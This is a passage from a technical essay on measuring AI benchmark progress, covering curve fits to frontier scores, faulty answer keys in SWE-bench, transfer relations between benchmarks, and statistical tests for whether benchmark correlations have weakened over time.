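We can infer little about benchmarks in general from these shares, because they exclude tests with fewer than five records, such as one that researchers tried twice and dropped. Ott and colleagues also list three reasons why a curve may level off: methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. Loss of interest is easy to overlook, so it helps to plot every attempt and not just the records. If a frontier score stays flat for two years, the plot shows whether hundreds of new models fell short of it or none were tested.

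Before the jump, the flat-then-jump shape looks the same as the levelling-off shape, so a flat stretch alone doesn't show that a benchmark is finished. A recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzle series, where Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and the two other models with results in the same table from Anthropic scored 1.5% and 7.8%. A few months earlier, models would have been bunched near the bottom, and a correlation between their ARC-AGI-3 scores and their scores on any other test would have been close to meaningless.

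Related benchmarks often level off one after another. Ott and colleagues show that CIFAR-100 scores kept rising after CIFAR-10 scores had flattened. Among models from that later period, the correlation between the two benchmarks would be weak simply because CIFAR-10 scores had little room left to improve.

### Fitting a curve to the frontier

A natural next step is to fit a curve to the frontier scores and read off the ceiling. Three curves are common:

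- A straight line, S = a + bt, where t is time. It has no ceiling and must sooner or later pass 100%.
- A logistic curve, S = F + (L − F) / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))), which rises from a floor F to a ceiling L at a rate set by k. It is steepest at time m, when it is halfway up.
- A Gompertz curve, S = F + (L − F) exp(−exp(−k(t − m))), which also runs from F to L but is steepest when it is only about 37% of the way up, so its approach to the ceiling is long and slow.

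*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits all three to the frontier scores of five language benchmarks and picks the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit.

| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Best fit | Fitted ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic | 94% |
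| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz | 104% |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line | None |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line | None |

These results show how little such fits can support. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is impossible. For GSM8K, the curve with the lowest AIC has no ceiling, although GSM8K has the least room left of the four benchmarks compared above. For MMLU, the AICs of the three curves are within 1.1 of each other, which is too close to choose between them. The logistic and Gompertz curves each have four parameters, fitted to between seven and ten points. With the usual small-sample correction to the AIC, the straight line would win for MMLU and HumanEval too. For GPQA Diamond, the result would depend on whether one counts the noise level as a parameter.

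More data helps only if it comes from the right part of the curve. Well before the midpoint, and with a floor of zero, the logistic curve is almost the same as L exp(−km) × exp(kt). The ceiling L then appears only in a product with exp(−km), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits as well as a low ceiling with an early one. Here are two invented benchmarks, one with a ceiling of 60% (k = 1.04, m = 3.34) and one with a ceiling of 100% (k = 1, m = 4):

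| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling of 60% | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 | 40 | 56 |
| Ceiling of 100% | 2 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 88 |

For the first three years the two are identical to the nearest point, and in the fourth they differ by less than the noise in many real scores. The ceiling becomes visible only once the curve has clearly begun to bend, and even then the bend may be a temporary pause rather than the ceiling.

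Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is a recent example. In the paper that introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. By November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* was 74.2%, with tools. The average gain was about 3 points a month, and a straight line through the two figures would pass 100% in summer 2027.

Progress between them was less even. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about the test, gives 64.7% with tools for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the same score in July, and Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 65.6%. A curve fitted to the scores of Anthropic's models at that point could easily have put the ceiling in the mid-60s. Fable 5.2 then scored almost 9 points higher than Fable 5.1. Some of the rise since 2025 also comes from tools such as web search, as Mythos Preview scored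 56.8% without them.

### Ceilings below 100%

Fitting a curve is a poor way to find a benchmark's maximum achievable score, and assuming it is 100% isn't safe either, because errors in the answer key lower the score of even a flawless model. A model can exceed the resulting limit only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. These errors also shrink the differences between models. If a fifth of the test is unsolvable, two models that solve 90% and 80% of the remaining questions will score 72% and 64% overall, so a 10-point gap becomes an 8-point gap.

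The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model changes the code without seeing the tests and gets credit only if every test passes. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the highest score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

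They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that the problem never mentioned. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution fails if it gives the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

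If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model, at 80.9%, would then have solved almost 97% of the sound problems. The slowdown would be due to saturation, though it would look like stagnation because the score is well below 100%.

But in July 2026, Anthropic reported a score above this ceiling, 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five trials. That is 480 problems, so the model must have passed at least 62 of the 82 that the engineers had marked as faulty, even if it solved all 418 others. Some of these were probably just very hard, since the audit's category included problems that were "extremely difficult or impossible". Contamination is another likely reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that the model could recall details of the original fixes. So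 a faulty test can lower some models' scores while other models pass it for reasons unrelated to skill.

The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but would have missed most of those that were too lenient. OpenAI's next audit found both kinds. The company reviewed the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. Frontier scores on those problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 broken problems, while the engineers counted 249.

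The share of faulty items doesn't translate directly into a ceiling on scores, because some faults lower scores and others raise them. If every broken problem rejected correct solutions, scores above roughly 70% should have been rare. But the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete solutions pass, for 9.4% of the benchmark.

Sometimes the evaluation setup, rather than the questions, limits scores. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly after it upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits for its own runs in February 2026. It is worth checking whether a larger token budget raises scores before attributing a plateau to the models or the test.

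### When a benchmark fails the check

A benchmark that stopped separating frontier models in 2025 is still usable for earlier years. The simplest remedy is to end the comparison at that date and treat later models as giving no evidence either way about transfer from A to B. The rule for choosing the date is best fixed before looking at the correlation, because an analyst who has already seen it may be tempted to cut the series where the relation begins to look bad. One such rule is to use the first quarter in which R for the top five falls below 2.7.

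If an audit has identified the faulty questions and per-question results are available, one can remove those questions and rescore every model. This may restore some of the lost separation, but the standard errors will be larger because fewer questions remain.

Dropping the models at the top of B because their scores have bunched together can distort the slope, because it selects models by their B scores. If those models matter, as they will for most forecasts, the comparison needs a harder benchmark in place of B that still separates them, with enough older models tested on it to show the relation over a range of scores.

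## Fitting the relation between two benchmarks

Even when both benchmarks still separate the models, the same scores can form a straight line on one plot and a plateau on another, depending on the scale of the axes. Four scales are common, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to gains near the top. Here is how large a gain of five percentage points appears on each.

| Scale | Formula for an accuracy p | From 50% to 55% | From 90% to 95% |
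| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw accuracy | p | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Logit | ln(p / (1 − p)) | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Log error | −ln(1 − p) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. A change in log error depends only on the ratio of the new error to the old, so going from 90% to 95% accuracy counts as much as going from 50% to 75%, because both halve the error rate.

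Now suppose that every model's odds of a correct answer are four times as high on B as on A:

| Score on A | 20 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on B | 50 | 80 | 94.1 | 98.7 |
| Points gained on B per point on A | | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Logits gained on B per logit on A | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B levels off on raw axes but follows a straight line with a slope of 1 on logit axes. The reverse happens with the line B = A − 10, where each point gained on A comes with a point gained on B, but the curve flattens on logit axes. Its slope there is 0.96 as A rises from 50 to 70, 0.73 from 70 to 90, and 0.36 from 90 to 98.

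Whether B has levelled off depends on the scale, and the right scale depends on what the scores are for. If a company pays someone to fix each mistake, any five-point gain saves the same amount, so raw accuracy is the better scale. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, improving per-step accuracy from 90% to 95% raises the chance of success from 12% to 36%, so a scale based on errors fits better.

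Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing before fitting. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) rescales accuracy p to (p − g)/(1 − g), where g is the accuracy expected from guessing. With four options, g is 25%, so an accuracy of 40% becomes 20%.

### A straight line or a ceiling

The best-known disagreement about the shape of the relation between accuracy on two datasets concerns image classifiers trained on one and then adapted to the other. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) trained 16 networks on ImageNet and tested them on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars and textures. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 when they froze each network and trained only a simple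 classifier on its features, and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network.

Both figures use the logit of accuracy, because a one-point gain means something different at 50% than at 99%. They also use each network's average over the 12 datasets. Averaging cancels much of the scatter on single datasets, so ImageNet accuracy may predict accuracy on any one of them less well. When the researchers instead trained each architecture from scratch on those datasets, the correlation fell to 0.55.

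In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) analyzed more than 4,800 training runs and over 20 tasks, and came to a different conclusion. Their A was accuracy on the pretraining data, which was either JFT (a Google collection of 303 million images in 18,000 classes) or ImageNet21K (14 million images in 21,000 classes). Their B was usually accuracy on a new task after a simple classifier had been trained on 1 to 25 images of each class. On most tasks, B seemed to be approaching a limit well below 100%, and on several it had already stopped rising.

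Abnar and colleagues object to the logit because it treats errors above and below 50% symmetrically and gives too much weight to very low accuracies. But they find that B saturates on logit axes too, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the disagreement. They suspect that Kornblith and colleagues saw a straight line because their networks covered a narrow range of accuracies, from 71.6% to 80.8% on ImageNet. To check that, we need a formula for the curve.

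### The power law with irreducible error

Abnar and colleagues work with errors, meaning 1 minus accuracy:

error on B = k × (error on A)^α + e_IR

The constant k sets how much of B's error depends on A, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks. The *irreducible error*, e_IR, is what remains on B when A's error reaches zero. The *saturation value* is B's accuracy at that point, 1 − e_IR. (If labeling errors or ambiguous images keep A's own error above zero, the saturation value is B's accuracy at A's lowest possible error.)

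Here are two invented curves, both with an irreducible error of 12% and so a saturation value of 88%:

| Error on A | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error on B with k = 0.5, α = 0.7 | 38.3% | 28.2% | 22.0% | 18.1% |
| Points gained on B per point on A | | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Error on B with k = 0.8, α = 1.5 | 32.2% | 19.2% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Points gained on B per point on A | | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

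With α = 0.7, successive halvings of A's error raise accuracy on B by 10.1, 6.2 and then 3.8 points. The gains on A shrink faster, so B gains more for each point gained on A, and the curve of B's accuracy against A's gets steeper.

The slope shows when this happens. Write a for accuracy on A and b for accuracy on B, so that b = 1 − e_IR − k(1 − a)^α. Differentiating gives

db/da = kα(1 − a)^(α − 1).

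As a approaches 1, the term 1 − a shrinks towards zero. If α is below 1, that term's exponent in the slope is negative, so the slope grows. If α equals 1, the slope is constant. Returns per point therefore fall only if α exceeds 1, whatever the irreducible error is.

A saturation value below 100% is thus not the same as diminishing returns per point. Abnar and colleagues treat the two as the same when they infer from the saturation value that, beyond some accuracy on A, further improvement on B is very small and not worth the cost of scaling up. As accuracy on A approaches 100%, the total gain left on B shrinks to zero, but so does the room for improvement on A. With α = 0.7, each additional point on A brings a larger gain on B than the point before it.

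On log-error axes, e_IR matters much more. If it is zero, the power law is a straight line with slope α. If it is positive, the slope is α × (1 − e_IR / error on B), which falls as the error on B approaches e_IR. In the α = 0.7 example, the slope falls from 0.48 in the first column to 0.24 in the last.

So the value of α matters a great deal, but Abnar and colleagues give their fitted exponents only as points on a plot, one for each task and number of training images. A table in the paper lists 0.60 and 0.75 next to α, but these values measure how consistently α rises with the number of training images per class, not whether α is above 1. A claim of diminishing returns based on this formula should include the exponent and its uncertainty.

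### Does the narrow range explain the straight line?

The 16 networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested could not have ruled out a plateau like the one in the curve with α = 1.5. If we place 16 networks on that curve at even intervals between 71.6% and 80.8% on A, their logit correlation is 0.999, and none is more than about 0.2 points from a straight line. A B score near 79% on a test of 3,000 images has a standard error of 0.7 points, so noise would hide the bend. The explanation therefore accounts for the shape of the relation.

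The range doesn't explain the scatter, however. Abnar and colleagues also stress that a model with much higher accuracy on A often does worse on B. Kornblith and colleagues saw something similar within their narrow range. When they used publicly available versions of the networks, the correlation for frozen features was low and statistically insignificant. It rose to 0.99 only after they retrained all the networks with the same settings.

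They traced the difference to four choices in the training recipe of one family of networks, including label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and dropout (switching off random units during training). These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on the new datasets was about as large as the gap between the best and worst networks. Kornblith and colleagues had held the recipe fixed, while Abnar and colleagues pooled runs with many recipes, which probably explains much of why their plots look so different.

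The accuracies in the two older studies can't be compared directly, because 50% on a test with 18,000 classes may well reflect a stronger model than 75% on one with 1,000. A better test would fit the full range of accuracies and a narrow part of it in the same data. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) allows this comparison. It includes one trend line for all its networks, whose ImageNet accuracies start at 56.5%, and another for those above 70%.

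### What the irreducible error does and does not include

Wrong labels or ambiguous images in B's test set would limit scores on B by themselves, as with the ceilings below 100% discussed above. Abnar and colleagues argue that their irreducible error must include more than this noise, because for the same B it changes with the pretraining dataset and the number of training images per class, neither of which can affect the noise in B's test images and labels.

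Their results mostly support this. Across eight tasks and two pretraining datasets, e_IR falls as the number of training images grows in 14 of the 16 combinations. For pictures of cats and dogs with ImageNet21K, it rises with the number of images (correlation 0.94), even though more examples should help. Perhaps the curve fit poorly there, or the limit was hard to estimate.

As with the ceiling of a logistic curve, this limit is hard to estimate from early data. To check their predictions, Abnar and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 45% accuracy on A and predicted those between 45% and 50%. The predictions were close, but that is a test five points ahead, and the saturation value describes what happens 50 points ahead. Here are two curves that almost coincide over the first half of the range:

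| Accuracy on A | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B with k = 0.5, α = 0.7, e_IR = 12% | 38.0% | 47.1% | 57.2% | 88.0% |
| B with k = 0.38, α = 1, e_IR = 24% | 38.0% | 47.5% | 57.0% | 76.0% |

Below 50% on A, the curves are at most 0.4 points apart, but their saturation values differ by 12 points. If the formula were slightly wrong, data from thousands of models in that range would not help much in estimating the saturation value.

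*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where researchers fit similar curves to a model's loss as training grows. It compares independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agree near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error differ greatly and are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten.

It is therefore better to report a range of saturation values than a single one. One way to find it is as follows:

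1. Set aside the models with the highest scores on A.
2. Pick a trial value for e_IR, starting at zero.
3. Subtract it from every model's error on B. If the trial value is right, ln(error on B − e_IR) = ln k + α ln(error on A), so an ordinary straight-line fit gives k and α.
4. Turn the predictions back into accuracies and record how far they are from the observed scores on B.
5. Repeat with higher trial values, stopping before the lowest error that any fitted model has reached on B.
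6. Keep every trial value that fits about as well as the best one, and report the range of saturation values and exponents.
7. Compare the predictions for the models set aside in the first step with those of a plain straight line.

If the range of exponents includes 1, we can't tell from the data whether returns per point are rising or falling. Resampling whole model families, as in the bootstrap described earlier, will usually widen the range.

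### The average model or the best models

A fit to all the dots describes the average model, so it depends on which models people happened to train. If one team adds 500 mediocre runs at 30% accuracy on A, the curve drops there, even though the best attainable result hasn't changed. Abnar and colleagues prefer to fit the upper edge of the dots, and justify this with *randomized classifiers*.

Suppose one model scores 40% on A and 50% on B, and another scores 50% and 70%. A system that tosses a fair coin for each image to choose which model's answer to use will score, on average, 45% on A and 60% on B. With a biased coin, it can reach any other point on the line between the two models' dots. Extending this to all the models gives the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains every dot. Its upper edge is the best accuracy on B that mixing existing models can achieve at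 each accuracy on A.

Adding mediocre models does not move the edge of the hull. Abnar and colleagues found that predictions from the hull had about a tenth of the error of predictions from all the dots, and that both methods worked with as few as 500 models.

But the hull can only show constant or falling returns per point, even if returns rise for the actual models, which is a drawback when testing for diminishing returns. Its upper edge can never get steeper from left to right, because a straight line between two dots would then pass above the dots between them. For example, the four models on the curve with α = 0.7 score 61.7%, 71.8%, 78.0% and 81.9% on B, with rising returns. A straight line from the first to the last passes 1.4 and 1.0 points above the middle two, so the hull would skip them and show constant returns.

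A flattening hull is therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns unless a fit to all the models flattens too. Because the hull consists of record scores, it also picks out the luckiest results on each benchmark. The hull is useful for estimating the highest score a model could get on B at a given score on A, but the average fit is better for forecasting the next ordinary model.

The models on the edge also differ from one B to another. Abnar and colleagues overlaid the best models for ImageNet on the plots for other tasks. These models were close to the top on several tasks but well below it on others, though the gap narrowed as accuracy on A rose.

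Abnar and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image network, in four sizes, on 2% to 100% of JFT, and for 7, 14 or 21 passes through the data, varying one factor at a time. For a given task, the results lay on roughly the same curve whichever factor they increased. Once they knew a model's accuracy on A, its size and the amount of data added little information. This supports pooling models of different sizes in one fit.

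Pooling networks trained by different methods is riskier. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023), ImageNet accuracy predicted few-shot accuracy on other datasets poorly for networks trained with labels, but well for 32 networks trained on images without labels. The best of those 32 reached only 77% on ImageNet, yet on the other datasets it beat every network trained with labels. A single line fitted to both groups would not describe either group well.

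### Why B can level off early

A network's early layers tend to pick up simple features that are useful for almost any image, while later layers capture details that matter for the training classes. To look for the cause of early saturation, Abnar and colleagues therefore trained the few-shot classifier on the output of each layer in turn, not only on the last layer before the *head*, the part that turns features into class labels.

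When B was ImageNet, which resembles JFT, later layers gave better results. B had leveled off early for UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs sorted by land use, and for a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue. The last layer was not the best for either set, and on the tissue images layer 5 or 6 did better. If what a network learns in its later layers doesn't help with B, improving those layers can raise A without raising B.

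Abnar and colleagues conclude that B saturates when the pretrained network lacks the fine details that B requires. The plots of accuracy by layer closely follow the plots of B against A, which fits this explanation. But both could also reflect how similar the two datasets are, and the experiment doesn't vary that similarity directly. Comparing layers is still a useful check that takes little compute when a model's internal features are accessible. If an earlier layer works as well on B as the last, further progress on A probably won't improve B much.

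In another experiment, the researchers varied *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small during training. They increased it for the head alone and kept it at 0.01 for the rest of the network. As the penalty grew, A improved at first and then declined. On many tasks B kept improving after A had begun to fall, especially when the classifier had seen few images of each class.

The head is discarded before the network moves to B, so anything stored there is lost. With a strong penalty on the head, more of the useful information seems to end up in the layers just below it. The researchers measured the size of each layer's weights and how clearly its output separated the classes, and both shifted toward those layers. Lowering the head's learning rate, which controls how fast it changes during training, had a similar effect.

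They also fine-tuned networks with two deliberately extreme settings on 19 tasks, using 1,000 training images for each.

| Task | Head weight decay of 0 | Head weight decay of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 51% | 79% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 42% | 65% |
| Street-view house numbers | 72% | 60% |
| Counting objects in computer-made images | 72% | 42% |
| Average over all 19 tasks | 69% | 68% |

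The average hardly moves, while single tasks gain or lose up to 30 points. No setting is best for every B, and an index that averages many benchmarks might not show such a trade-off at all. The result also means that a developer can't assume a particular way of raising A will move a model along the fitted curve, because the curve only describes how scores differ between existing models.

### Fits in language models

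For language models, researchers often use pretraining loss as A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text, averaged over many pieces, so lower is better. It takes little compute to measure, and it often changes smoothly where accuracy does not.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a relation of nearly the same form as in image classification:

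loss on B = K × (loss on A − E_A)^κ + E_B

Here E_A and E_B are the lowest losses that models trained on A's data could reach on A and B. The exponent κ has the same role as α, so returns per unit of loss fall only if κ exceeds 1. The researchers trained 528 models on six datasets. As models trained on English web text got better at English, their gains on computer code shrank. But on question-answering tests, where B was the loss on the correct answer, returns often increased.

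Whether one curve fits many models depends mostly on their training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved states of models during training. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, while changing the model size, the optimizer settings or even the architecture, from Llama to the very different Mamba, had little or no effect. Commercial models trained on different, undisclosed data may therefore scatter around several curves, and a change in what developers train on could look like a weaker link between two benchmarks.

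Mayilvahanan and colleagues also show how much the scale used to measure B matters. One Mamba model never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but its loss on the correct answers kept following the curve. A plot of accuracy would have shown no transfer.

Getting from loss to accuracy takes another fit. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposes

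average error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss),

where ε is the error of a very weak model and k and γ come from the data. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) tries five transformations of the loss and settles on the same exponential form. On six English tests it accounts for between 84% and 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. Many others fit a logistic curve instead, with the guessing level as its floor. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), that approach assumes both that the curve has the right shape and that the average loss contains all the information needed to predict the score.

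The assumption about the average loss is weaker. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger models keep doing better on other tasks after their pretraining loss has stopped falling. In the image experiments, by contrast, size mattered only through A. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that translation quality can get worse while the loss falls.

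*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the one with the head. It compares models that differ only in their weight decay during pretraining and are then fine-tuned for reasoning tasks. Models with lower loss usually do better on the tasks, but three of the five groups of models include exceptions, so the weight decay that gives the lowest loss may not give the best task results.

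Some newer results look more favorable. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of all sizes, trained using several methods of expanding limited data, fall on a single curve of accuracy against loss. But the accuracy is averaged over five tests, which can hide differences between them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate curve for every combination of benchmark and dataset, because the relation varies considerably with how the training data was chosen.

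A curve that fits the data well can still forecast poorly. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the accuracy of the largest from the smaller ones. Logistic curves relating loss-like measures to accuracy had an R² above 0.95. But forecasts that first predicted loss from the amount of computation, then accuracy from loss, had relative errors of 6.4% to 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for a formula that predicted accuracy directly from computation. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step, which the second step amplifies. The direct formula's true advantage may be smaller, since its average error is 4.7% in their breakdown by benchmark.

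They also tried the more flexible curve that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) for relations that bend. It fitted the smaller models better than the simple formula (R² of 0.993 against 0.986) but predicted the larger ones slightly worse. This is a reason to judge a curve relating two public benchmarks by how well it predicts held-out models that score highest on A, rather than by its R².

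Most of these studies test models straight after pretraining, but the models people use go through further training. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of data, fine-tuned them to follow instructions, and compared their accuracy on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two averaged 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. It was negative on some benchmarks, including WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where it was −0.31 for the smaller models.

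With only nine mixtures, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.81 to 0.45, so the results for single benchmarks are very uncertain. The averages are more informative, and they are far below the 0.99 that Kornblith and colleagues found. Here A and B are the same test, run on the same model before and after fine-tuning.

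## Testing whether the relation has weakened over time

A curve fitted to every available model describes the average relation over the whole period, so it can fit well overall even after the newest models have stopped following it. To test for a change, we have to fit older and newer models separately and compare the results. We should settle the details of this test before seeing the results, as with the cut-off date for a worn-out benchmark.

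1. Before plotting B against A, fix the windows (the periods to compare), the scale of the axes and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Fit a straight line in each window and record its slope, the correlation, the *residual scatter* (the standard deviation of the residuals) and the *spread* on A (the standard deviation of the A scores).
3. Adjust for release date and fit again.
4. Test whether the slope and the scatter have changed, and only then interpret the correlation.
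5. Resample whole model families, as described earlier, to see how much each result could vary by chance.

A result tested against a threshold fixed in advance still needs an interval. Zhu predicted that adjusting for date would lower the share of variation explained by a general factor on one leaderboard by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, so Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. But the bootstrap interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data were compatible with both no drop and a drop twice the threshold.

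### Choosing the windows

Fixed windows split the models at dates chosen beforehand. A rolling window holds, say, 30 consecutive models and moves forward one model at a time. An expanding window starts with the oldest models and adds newer ones without dropping any.

Rolling windows are good for plots but awkward for tests, because neighboring windows of 30 models share 29 of them. A single odd model therefore affects 30 consecutive values and can produce what looks like a lasting dip.

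Expanding windows are worse, because the old models can hide a weaker relation among the new ones. Suppose 90 older models have a correlation of 0.90, with a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 points on A. Ten newer models then score 25 points higher on average on both benchmarks, but have zero correlation among themselves, with standard deviations of 4 points on A and 6.3 on B. The correlation over all 100 models rises to 0.92, because the gap between the old and new groups outweighs the lack of correlation within the new group.

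Krakauer measured how much of the variation in scores on four language benchmarks a single dimension accounted for. In an expanding window, the share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% and ending at 93.3%. In three successive fixed windows from March 2023 on, it was 92%, 80% and 64%. The last figure comes from only four models, so the size of the decline is very uncertain, but the expanding window would have hidden even a large one.

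Correlations from small windows are unreliable in any design. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared dozens of benchmarks and found that, with few models, the standard deviation of Kendall's correlation across different selections of models approached 0.25. They recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of quality. This makes the estimate steadier but would dilute a weakening that affects only the frontier. They also recommend reporting the correlation among neighbors in the ranking, in groups of 5, 10 and 20, which would help detect such a weakening. However, benchmarks agree less on these groups than on random ones of the same size, even when nothing has changed.

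### Shared time trends

Two quantities that both change steadily will correlate even if they are unrelated. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95, and by the usual test the odds against getting this by chance were many millions to one.

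The usual test assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, but both of Yule's series had been falling for decades. He showed how misleading this can be with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is close to a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, and values near zero are the least common. A few years of rising benchmark scores are a short stretch of this kind.

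*Date adjustment* removes the shared trend. In each window, regress the A scores on release date, do the same for the B scores, and correlate the two sets of residuals. The result is the partial correlation

r_adj = (r_AB − r_At × r_Bt) / √((1 − r_At²)(1 − r_Bt²)),

where r_At and r_Bt are the correlations of A and B with date. If two unrelated benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with date, their scores will correlate at 0.64, and the adjustment brings this down to zero. Effects of this size are realistic. In Krakauer's data, date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in single benchmarks, and two otherwise unrelated benchmarks at those two levels would correlate at about 0.58.

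But the adjustment also lowers the correlation when the link is real. Suppose B depends only on A, with a correlation of 0.90, and A has a correlation of 0.8 with date. The correlation of B with date is then 0.72, and the adjusted correlation between A and B is 0.78, even though none of the original 0.90 was spurious. The correlation falls because the adjustment narrows the spread on A to 60% of what it was, and a narrower spread lowers a correlation by itself. The slope is more informative because the adjustment leaves it unchanged here but reduces it to zero for the two unrelated benchmarks.

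In some cases the adjustment removes most of what we want to measure. If a new training method raises every developer's scores on A and B in the same few months, the link between the benchmarks is mostly in the trend. Zhu similarly argues that the part of the scores aligned with date contains real progress. It therefore makes sense to report both the unadjusted and adjusted fits. The unadjusted fit is more useful to a forecaster who wants to know whether B will keep rising as A does, while the adjusted fit is better for a buyer choosing among models released at about the same time.

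The windows should also cover similar lengths of time. If the early window covers three years and the late one six months, the trend inflates the early correlation much more, and the relation will seem to weaken. Fitting one trend line across all the years won't fix this if progress has sped up or slowed down, because the residuals on both benchmarks will then follow a similar curve over time.

*Differencing*, which needs no trend line, compares each model with its predecessor from the same developer and relates the change in A to the change in B. Any steady trend then only shifts the average change. The differences are noisier than the scores, because each contains the errors of two scores. On the earlier 500-question test, the scores have a reliability of 0.97 if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true changes from one model to the next have a standard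 deviation of 5 points, the reliability of the differences is only 0.80.

### When the models become more alike

Range restriction has the opposite effect and makes a stable relation look weaker. If the spread on A shrinks to a fraction u of its earlier value and nothing else changes, the correlation r becomes

r′ = u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²).

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives this formula for selection on A itself. The paper is about how well tests predict job performance. Employers face the same problem because they only see the performance of the applicants they hired.

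Consider 30 early models with a spread of 10 points on A, a slope of 1, a residual scatter of 4.8 points and a correlation of 0.90. Thirty later models follow the same line with the same scatter, but their spread on A is only 4 points. With u = 0.4, the formula gives

r′ = 0.36 / √(1 − 0.84 × 0.81) = 0.64.

The standard way to compare two correlations is Fisher's test. It converts each one with the formula f(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which makes the sampling error nearly independent of r, and divides the difference by its standard error:

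z = (f(r₁) − f(r₂)) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)).

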